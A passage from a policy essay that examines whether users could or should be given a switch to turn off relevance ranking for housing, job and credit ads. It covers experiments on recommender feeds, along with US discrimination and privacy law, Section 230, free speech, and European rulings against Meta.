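Using a slider also requires knowing what to ask for. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) interviewed 12 users of Chinese content apps. All 12 found their feeds repetitive at times, but nine could not say what they would rather see. The researchers then built a feed that comments on what a person has been viewing and offers a few options to click. In a laboratory study with 28 people, users explored an average of 7.4 content categories with this feed, compared with 4.1 when they had to start a conversation with a chatbot themselves.

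Someone looking for warehouse work can easily say so in a blank box asking for their preferences, but the box would be little use to someone who would leave their job only for something they haven't thought of. A platform could offer that person a short list to choose from, including an option to see a bit of everything.

### Feeds without ranking

The closest large-scale parallel to turning off relevance ranking is replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) made this change for thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 US election. Users with chronological feeds spent much less time on the apps. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though Facebook users saw less uncivil language. After three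 months, their political attitudes and knowledge had not measurably changed.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a 20% to 50% fall in use and engagement across experiments that either made feeds chronological or had people leave Facebook. That range is a poor guide to the effect of a relevance switch, which would leave ordinary posts and product ads unchanged. The fall in use explains why platforms resist unranked feeds, but it is weaker evidence about how users felt, since they may have been bored or glad to get away.

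The rise in untrustworthy content is a clearer warning, because ranking filters out some bad material as a side effect and removing it can let that material back in. This is a reason to keep a separate check on the quality of high-stakes ads. Unranked job ads would also lack a filter that unranked posts have. A chronological feed shows mainly people and pages that the user has chosen to follow, but users don't follow employers they have never heard of.

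### A recommender that learned the wrong lesson

An experiment by Luo and colleagues on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows how a system that keeps learning can undo a well-meant change. In spring 2022, the platform wanted people to use it less late at night, so it had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For about a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., it gave these videos a small ranking boost for a randomly chosen group of users, until each of them had received one.

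The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the users who were supposed to go to bed spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night than the comparison group. Eight weeks after the boost ended, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues favour the explanation that the system had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have watched. It had little data to correct this, because people cannot respond to videos they don't see. The sleep reminders produced new responses, which led the system to recommend more celebrity entertainment and related material such as games and anime. The reminders may also have worked as advertisements and made people keener on celebrities. The lasting changes in recommendations across many categories fit the first explanation better, but both effects could have happened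 together.

The platform, rather than users, ran this campaign. But a switch that let users turn off relevance ranking would also show them ads that the models would have withheld, and their clicks would provide new data. That data could be useful if it corrected an underestimate of women's interest in warehouse jobs, so that the models showed ads for those jobs to other women too.

The new data could also do harm. Suppose someone with relevance off clicks on an ad for a high-interest loan out of curiosity. If the platform feeds that click into its models, the person may see more offers of expensive credit after turning relevance back on. They may also see gambling ads in the meantime, since the switch does not cover those. A rule for the switch would therefore need to specify whether platforms may learn from clicks on unranked ads. A reasonable compromise would let platforms use the clicks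 in aggregate to correct their estimates for whole groups of ads, but not add them to the individual's profile.

The experiment also suggests that a short trial could be misleading. Most of the campaign's effect came after it ended, and a switch that changed what the models learned could have a similarly delayed effect.

### From films and news to jobs and loans

Findings on whether people notice and use a control probably apply fairly well to job ads. A menu for housing ads is as hard to find as one for films, and people keep default settings in many areas of life. Unemployed people might search harder for a useful setting, but only if they suspected that one existed.

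The findings about satisfaction apply much less to housing, job and credit ads. Someone choosing a film can tell within minutes whether the suggestions appeal to them, and a bad film loses them only an evening. They can adjust the controls and try again the next day. A person may look for a flat or take out a large loan only a few times in their life, so they get little practice. It may take months or years to learn whether a flat or loan that looked attractive was a good choice, and the result depends on much besides the ad.

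Asking users whether they were happy with their job ads would be a weak test of a switch that turns off relevance ranking. People who turn it off might complain about useless ads and still be more likely to find a better job, while others might enjoy the feeling of control but miss the one vacancy that suited them. A proper trial would offer the switch to a random group of users and compare their applications, interviews and job offers with those of users who weren't offered it. For credit ads, it would compare the interest rates people ended up paying.

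Such a trial would have to be very large. If 1% of users got a job through an ad in a given year, and turning relevance off raised that to 1.2%, researchers would need about 43,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trials of controls over films and news had between 19 and 102 participants in total. Only a platform, or researchers working with one, could run an experiment as large as this, but that size is ordinary for platforms. The analysis of the sleep reminders covered 200,000 people.

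## Whether the law requires or permits such a control

No US or EU law appears to require a setting that turns off relevance predictions only for housing, job and credit ads. Discrimination law concerns who sees these ads and rarely requires specific settings. Privacy law gives people settings, but some do not cover a platform's own data and others apply to all ads. A legislature could require a setting specific to these ads, but platforms would probably challenge such a law in court.

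### US discrimination law

The Fair Housing Act bans discrimination in housing and home loans based on race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability and family status. In 2015 the US Supreme Court confirmed that the Act covers intentional discrimination and also disparate impact, where a policy that looks neutral puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. Skew from relevance predictions usually fits disparate impact better, because it can arise without anyone at the platform intending it.

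HUD (2024) applied the Act to ad delivery in its guidance for advertisers and platforms. In one example, a mortgage lender targets a whole metropolitan area to avoid neglecting Black neighbourhoods. The delivery system predicts that people in richer, whiter neighbourhoods are the most likely to respond, and shows the ad only to them. That may break the law even though the lender intended to reach Black neighbourhoods too.

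The guidance describes a three-step test for disparate impact:

1. The person suing must prove that a practice harms a protected group more than others, or perpetuates segregation.
2. The platform must then prove that the practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest.
3. If it succeeds, the person suing can still win by proving that another practice would serve the same interest with less discriminatory effect.

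A platform with a relevance switch might argue at the first step that users were free to turn the ranking off. But a court would look at who actually saw the ads. In the earlier take-up example, 30% of men and 15% of women saw a job ad with relevance on, and 22.5% of each group saw it with relevance off. For hiring tests, US government agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that a group's selection rate suggests a problem if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Suppose a court borrowed that rule for ads, and equal shares of men and women used the switch:

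| Users with relevance off | Men who see the ad | Women who see the ad | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| 10% | 29.25% | 15.75% | 54% |
| 50% | 26.25% | 18.75% | 71% |
| Two-thirds | 25% | 20% | 80% |

Two-thirds of users would have to turn off relevance ranking before the ad met the four-fifths rule. That rule is not decisive even in hiring cases, but the calculation shows that a rarely used setting would do little to change the evidence against a platform.

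The platform could not easily treat an untouched setting as consent either. A user who has never opened the settings menu has agreed to much less than a worker who signs a contract, and the Supreme Court said in *Alexander v. Gardner-Denver* (1974) that even workers cannot waive in advance their rights under Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination.

At the third step, the switch might even help the person suing. A platform that already delivers job ads without relevance predictions to some users has shown that it can, so the person suing could argue that unranked delivery should be the default. The platform would reply that this default serves its interest in efficient advertising less well, citing the higher cost per applicant. Still, this legal risk gives platforms a reason not to build the switch unless a law requires it.

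Platforms also defend skewed delivery by saying that fewer members of one group are interested. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, answers this with *Henderson v. United States* (1950), a railway segregation case in which the Supreme Court held that low demand among Black passengers did not justify refusing service to one of them. Brody formerly led the legal team that developed the case in his title, so he is arguing for one side. His comparison is also imperfect because the railway sorted people openly by race, whereas a relevance model uses each person's own clicks. The comparison is closest when the model knows little about someone and relies on what similar people did.

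Title VII applies to employers, unions and employment agencies, so anyone suing a platform over job ads must show that the platform is one of these. The statute defines an employment agency as anyone who regularly undertakes to procure employees for an employer, with or without pay. That might describe Meta, but Meta would surely dispute it. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so no government agency can remove it by changing a regulation.

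The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is less suited to regulating ad ranking, because it mainly protects people who apply for credit, and someone who never sees a loan ad may never apply. Mortgage ads are the exception, because the Fair Housing Act also covers them.

### The retreat of federal agencies

HUD withdrew the 2024 guidance on September 17, 2025, along with seven other documents, according to its *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026). HUD now keeps guidance only if it meets tests such as reducing the burden of compliance. In the notice, HUD also says the law guarantees "equality of opportunity, not equality of outcome". The guidance was never binding, however, and the Act itself has not changed. People can still sue within two years of the discrimination they allege.

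Credit regulators have gone further. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not authorize disparate impact claims", according to National Mortgage News' *HUD says sharing crime, school data doesn't violate Fair Housing Act*. The law firm Cooley's *HUD Clarifies Scope of Fair Housing Act's Steering Prohibition* describes a coordinated move among federal regulators towards pursuing only intentional discrimination. An April 2025 executive order had directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

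This change affects the switch and the VRS differently. The switch needs no data on race, but the VRS adjusts bids to change the racial make-up of an audience. A regulator concerned mainly with intent might call that discrimination. HUD urges anyone who may have broken the Act while following the old guidance to correct the problem promptly. The notice does not mention the VRS, which came from a settlement rather than the guidance. Still, a platform choosing a voluntary measure now has more legal reason to prefer one that ignores race.

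### The District of Columbia case

With federal agencies less active, the main test of ad delivery in a US court is a private lawsuit under local law, which the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, filed against Meta in February 2025. The group alleges that Meta steers for-profit college ads towards Black users and public college ads towards white users. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann found this pattern in their 2024 audit.

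The group claims that Meta broke the District's Human Rights Act, which requires businesses that serve the public, with or without physical premises, to serve everyone equally. It argues that personalised advertising is a service that Facebook and Instagram provide to their users, and that Black users get a worse version of it. The group also accuses Meta of deception, because Meta tells users that it picks the ads most relevant and valuable to them while allegedly choosing college ads partly by race.

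In July 2025, the Superior Court of the District of Columbia let both claims go ahead in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. Meta had asked the court to apply a narrower provision about ads that announce discrimination, such as an ad stating that a business will not serve Black customers. Judge Williams disagreed because the complaint concerns who receives the ads, not their content. She also found that the group had identified a specific practice, the delivery algorithm, and linked it to a disparity, as a disparate-impact claim requires.

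At that stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true, and Meta can still win by disproving them or by justifying its delivery. But the ruling establishes, at least in one trial court, that someone can bring such a case without accusing any advertiser.

A well-explained switch might answer part of the deception claim, since users would know how Meta picks their ads and could turn relevance ranking off. It would not answer the discrimination claim for people who left it on. If the setting described ranked ads as "most relevant to you", Meta would be repeating the allegedly misleading statement at issue in the lawsuit.

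Brody recommends the deception argument to state attorneys general because its legal test differs from the one for disparate impact, so it could survive if courts narrow disparate impact. The argument has a precedent in a 1968 Federal Trade Commission finding that landlords had deceived the public by advertising homes without disclosing that they would not rent to Black tenants.

### Opt-outs in state privacy laws

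Many US states now let residents opt out of "targeted advertising". Laws such as Virginia's and Colorado's define this as advertising based on what someone does on other companies' websites and apps, and exclude ads based on activity on the company's own sites and apps. California's right to stop businesses from sharing personal data for advertising has a similar limit. If user B opted out, Meta could no longer use B's visits to a shoe shop's website, but it could still use years of clicks on Facebook and Instagram. The prediction that B has a 1% chance of clicking on the warehouse job ad might not change.

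Several of these laws also let people opt out of profiling that leads to significant decisions about them. Colorado's definition covers decisions that result in the provision or denial of housing, lending or employment opportunities, among other things. B's lawyer could argue that a job ad is an employment opportunity. Meta could reply that the employer decides who gets the job and that B can still apply. Meta's reading seems more natural, since a person who misses the ad has lost a chance to hear about the job but has not been turned down for it.

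The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2018 guidelines, European regulators said that targeted ads typically have no such effect but sometimes might, for example when someone in financial difficulty keeps seeing ads for high-interest loans. It is harder to prove that not seeing an ad had a significant effect.

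California's privacy agency finalised rules on automated decisions in September 2025. From January 2027, businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions about housing, lending, jobs, education or health care must let people opt out, with some exceptions. The rules exclude advertising to a consumer from the definition of a significant decision, so they do not require an opt-out for ads. An earlier draft would have covered advertising based on a company's own data about people's behaviour, but the agency dropped that part.

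California could come close to the proposed switch with one amendment that counts the delivery of housing, job and credit ads as a significant decision. The state would also have to say what should replace the prediction, because nobody can choose ads by hand for millions of people the way a human can read a job application when someone opts out of automated screening.

### Section 230

Platforms would probably challenge a state mandate under Section 230, a 1996 federal law that overrides inconsistent state laws. Under Section 230, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. In the District of Columbia case, Meta argued that the lawsuit sought to hold it liable for the content of ads that the colleges wrote.

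The Superior Court of the District of Columbia rejected this argument at the same preliminary stage. It held that Section 230 protects Meta only from harms that originate in other people's content. A college ad may be lawful, but the alleged harm comes from Meta's decision about who sees it. The judge also anticipated the reply that there would be no harm without the ads, and followed an earlier ruling in the same court that this kind of connection is not enough for Section 230 to apply.

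The same reasoning would help defend a law that required a relevance switch, because such a law would regulate how a platform selects ads without making it liable for their content. Other courts are divided. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the highest court in Massachusetts ruled in April 2026 that Section 230 does not bar the state's claims about the design of Meta's apps. But in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred a lawsuit over Facebook's promotion of racist material, because the court considered arranging other people's content part of a publisher's job. The dispute extends to ads. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports that in July the Consumer Federation of America was still contesting Meta's claim to immunity.

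Congress could avoid the problem by writing an exception into a federal mandate. A platform that offered the switch voluntarily would also take on some legal risk. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect Yahoo from a claim that it had broken a promise to remove harmful content. A user who turned relevance off and then learned that the setting did nothing might have a similar claim.

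### Free speech

A platform could also argue that ranking is its own speech, which the First Amendment protects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts according to its own standards. The Court left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

A California law on "addictive feeds" has begun to test that question. The law stops platforms from giving minors feeds based on their personal data unless a parent agrees. Meta, TikTok and Google asked for a preliminary injunction against that provision, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused in August 2026 (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). The companies argued that their feeds convey a message to users, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Judge Davila replied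 that a model predicts this from people's past behaviour without understanding the content, and he called the result "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He was not persuaded by the argument that human employees had chosen engagement as the goal.

On this reasoning, a relevance switch would be fairly easy to defend, because it would remove the predicted click, the part of the auction that most resembles Davila's mirror. The platform could keep its advertising rules and quality score, which are closer to the kind of judgment that *Moody* protected.

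Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, objects that the ruling also makes it harder for minors to find lawful content they enjoy. This objection is weak against a switch that adults choose for themselves, but stronger if the law turns relevance ranking off by default, because some people would lose ads they wanted without having asked to. According to Swift (2026), in *US social media orders on Meta, Google, TikTok augur trouble*, lawyers expect appeals, so the ruling may not last.

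The Section 230 and First Amendment defences may also undermine each other. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an article by the law firm Crowell & Moring, considers the argument that if ranking is the platform's own contribution and falls outside Section 230, the First Amendment should protect it as the platform's speech. Davila's order suggests that a platform could lose both protections. Platforms can fairly answer that newspapers also express themselves by arranging other people's words. Higher courts have not yet settled the point.

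Platforms have a weaker First Amendment claim over job ads than over ordinary posts. In *Pittsburgh Press v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973), the Supreme Court let a city stop a newspaper from printing job ads under separate headings for men and women, although the newspaper argued that the layout was an editorial decision. Ad delivery has no headings that discourage women from applying, but the case shows that a publisher's freedom to arrange job ads has limits. Commercial advertising also gets less protection than political speech.

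### What Europeans can already refuse

European law comes closer to giving users this control. Under the GDPR, anyone can object to the use of their data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose. The company must then stop, even if it claims that its business interest outweighs the objection.

Companies have disputed whether ads in a feed are direct marketing. Tanya O'Carroll, a British campaigner, sued Meta under the UK version of this right, and the UK data protection regulator supported her. Meta settled in March 2025 by agreeing to stop using her data to target ads at her, so no court ruled on the question. If the right does cover feed ads, it is broader than the proposed switch, because it also applies to personalised ads for other products, such as shoes. The wording does not seem to prevent someone from objecting only to profiling for job ads, but it does not require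 platforms to provide a separate button for that.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. One could read this requirement as covering ads, because the Act defines recommender systems as automated systems that suggest or prioritise information, and ads as a kind of information. But the Act deals with ads in separate articles, which require platforms to explain why a user sees an ad and ban ads based on profiling with sensitive data. Sensitive data includes ethnicity and religion but not sex. Platforms have applied the unprofiled option to posts and videos, so a regulator or court would need to adopt the broader reading before users could demand unprofiled job ads.

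In October 2025, an Amsterdam court of first instance ordered Meta to remember when a user had chosen a feed of posts not based on profiling, instead of returning them to the ranked one. A relevance switch for ads would need the same protection, because a job seeker might otherwise turn ranking off once and not notice that it had come back.

The Digital Markets Act also requires the largest platforms to get consent before they combine personal data across their services, and to offer a less personalised equivalent to people who refuse. Meta initially let Europeans choose only between personalised ads and a paid subscription, and the European Commission fined it €200 million for this in April 2025. By then Meta had added a free option with "less personalised ads". In December 2025 the Commission announced that from January 2026 Meta would let EU users choose between sharing all their data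 and sharing less data and seeing less personalised ads.

Less personalisation does not necessarily reduce skew. When Meta introduced the free option in November 2024, it said these ads would depend on what a person was viewing and on a few facts such as age, sex, location and how the person engages with ads. In the earlier example with a cutoff of 1.4%, a model that correctly predicted each person's click rate showed the job ad to 69% of men and 31% of women. A model that used only sex would predict the group average, 1.5% for every man and 1.3% for every woman, so it would show the ad to all of the men and none of the women.

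Meta's option uses more information than that, so the real effect would be milder. But it shows why a law should specify which predictions the platform must stop making, not only how much data it may use.

The EU's AI Act also lists the use of AI to place targeted job ads as high-risk. Once they apply, the Act's duties for such systems will include checking data for bias and providing for human oversight, but not giving users a right to turn the system off.

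### The Dutch and French decisions

In 2025 two European equality bodies concluded that Meta's delivery of job ads was discriminatory. Both cases resulted from Global Witness's tests. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found sex discrimination, but not age discrimination, and held that Meta had failed in its duty of care to Dutch users. Meta argued that Dutch institutions had no jurisdiction over it. At the end of the year, France's Defender of Rights also found Meta's algorithms unlawful and gave the company three months to fix the problem.

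Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, brought the complaints. Berty Bannor, one of its lawyers, told the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı in an October 2026 interview (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*) that Meta had acknowledged at the Dutch hearing that its algorithm uses sex, age, location and interests. She described the ruling as the first in Europe to hold a large technology company to account under a country's equal treatment law.

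Neither body can force Meta to comply, because their findings are not binding like a court judgment. Anyone seeking an enforceable order would have to go to court and could use the findings as evidence. It is unclear whether Meta changed how it delivers job ads in France within the three months, or in the Netherlands since.

Facebook already had ad settings, including one to see less of a topic, when Global Witness ran its tests, and these did not prevent the Dutch finding. If Meta owes users a duty of care, it has to prevent discrimination in how it delivers ads to them by default. A relevance switch might help meet that duty but would probably not be enough.

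### A feed choice for American teenagers

The closest US precedent for a compulsory control comes from a lawsuit about children's use of social media. According to the California Attorney General, a coalition of 51 attorneys general settled with Meta in August 2026, days after the trial began. Meta denied liability. PPC Land, a trade news site, published a detailed examination of the agreement.

Meta has until late December 2026 to let teenagers choose a non-personalised feed as their default. This feed shows posts from friends and accounts they follow, in chronological order. Meta must offer the choice within ten days of identifying a new teenage account and again every 90 days, unless the teenager turns the reminders off. It may not preselect or favour either answer, and must ask about the feed separately from other settings. Parents who supervise an account can make the choice.

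The settlement covers users under 18 in 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. Texas, Florida and New Mexico were not parties when the judge approved it. The settlement does not affect high-stakes ads, because Meta's label for those ads generally sets the minimum age of the audience at 18. In addition, the definition of the feed concerns posts from people the teenager knows or follows, and sets no rule for how Meta should choose the ads between them.

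It is useful for the relevance switch because of how it is drafted. Repeating the question reaches people who never open a settings menu, and keeping it neutral guards against companies wording it to get the answer they want. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and internal data, and must publish a summary of each report. Guidehouse, which checks the VRS, had much less access.

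The settlement is weaker evidence that a legislature could impose such a control, because Meta agreed to it after years of litigation to end the states' claims. It does suggest that Meta can build a neutral prompt on this scale and have an outsider check it.

### Whether to make the switch compulsory

Platforms have little reason to offer an effective relevance switch voluntarily, because unranked ads earn them less per showing and the switch could become evidence against them in a disparate-impact case. Meta introduced both its less personalised ads in Europe and its feed choice for American teenagers after legal pressure. The one outside test that compared ad categories found that the VRS had much less effect on ads labelled as job or credit ads, for which no settlement set targets, than on ads labelled as housing ads.

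A mandate could also specify the features that determine whether anyone benefits from the control. It could set the default or require platforms to ask users a neutral question, and it could list the parts of the system that must stop using predictions about the user. Otherwise, a platform could comply by offering a setting that is hard to find and changes only the auction.

Supporters can add that there is a clear way to test whether a switch works. An auditor could use the ranking models' predictions to split the users who have relevance off into the half most likely to click on a job ad and the half least likely. If the switch works, both halves should see the ad at about the same rate, such as 22.5%. If 27% of the first half and 18% of the second see it, predictions are still affecting delivery somewhere. The test needs no data on race or sex, but it does need the platform's scores, so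 outsiders could run it only if the law gave them access. It would work best with reserved slots, because competing product ads could otherwise produce a difference by themselves.

Opponents reply that a compulsory switch makes users responsible for a problem they did not cause. By contrast, HUD asked nothing of users in its withdrawn guidance. It told platforms to test their systems with pairs of equivalent ads, look for less discriminatory models and make sure predictions were equally accurate for every group. A neutral prompt reduces the burden on users but does not remove it, especially if every platform has its own prompt. Europeans have learned to click whatever closes a cookie banner.

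The cost to employers is a weaker objection if the switch is optional and few people use it. Building separate shortlists and slots would burden a small platform more than it would burden Meta, so a law could follow the example of the Digital Services Act and limit the requirement to very large platforms.

The most serious objection to requiring a switch is that it could replace a better remedy. A legislature might consider the problem solved once it had required one, and platforms would have good reason to lobby for protection from lawsuits in return. If few people then used the switch, nearly all of the skew would remain, and people who miss out on job ads would have lost the right to sue over it.

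A mandate could state that offering the switch is no defence to a claim of discrimination. It could also make such claims easier to prove. Plaintiffs in a disparate-impact case must show that a practice caused a disparity, which outside auditors struggle to do. The mandate could require platforms to turn relevance off for a small random sample of users and publish the results. If men and women in the sample saw a job ad at the same rate but a gap remained among other users, a court would have direct evidence that the relevance predictions caused the gap.
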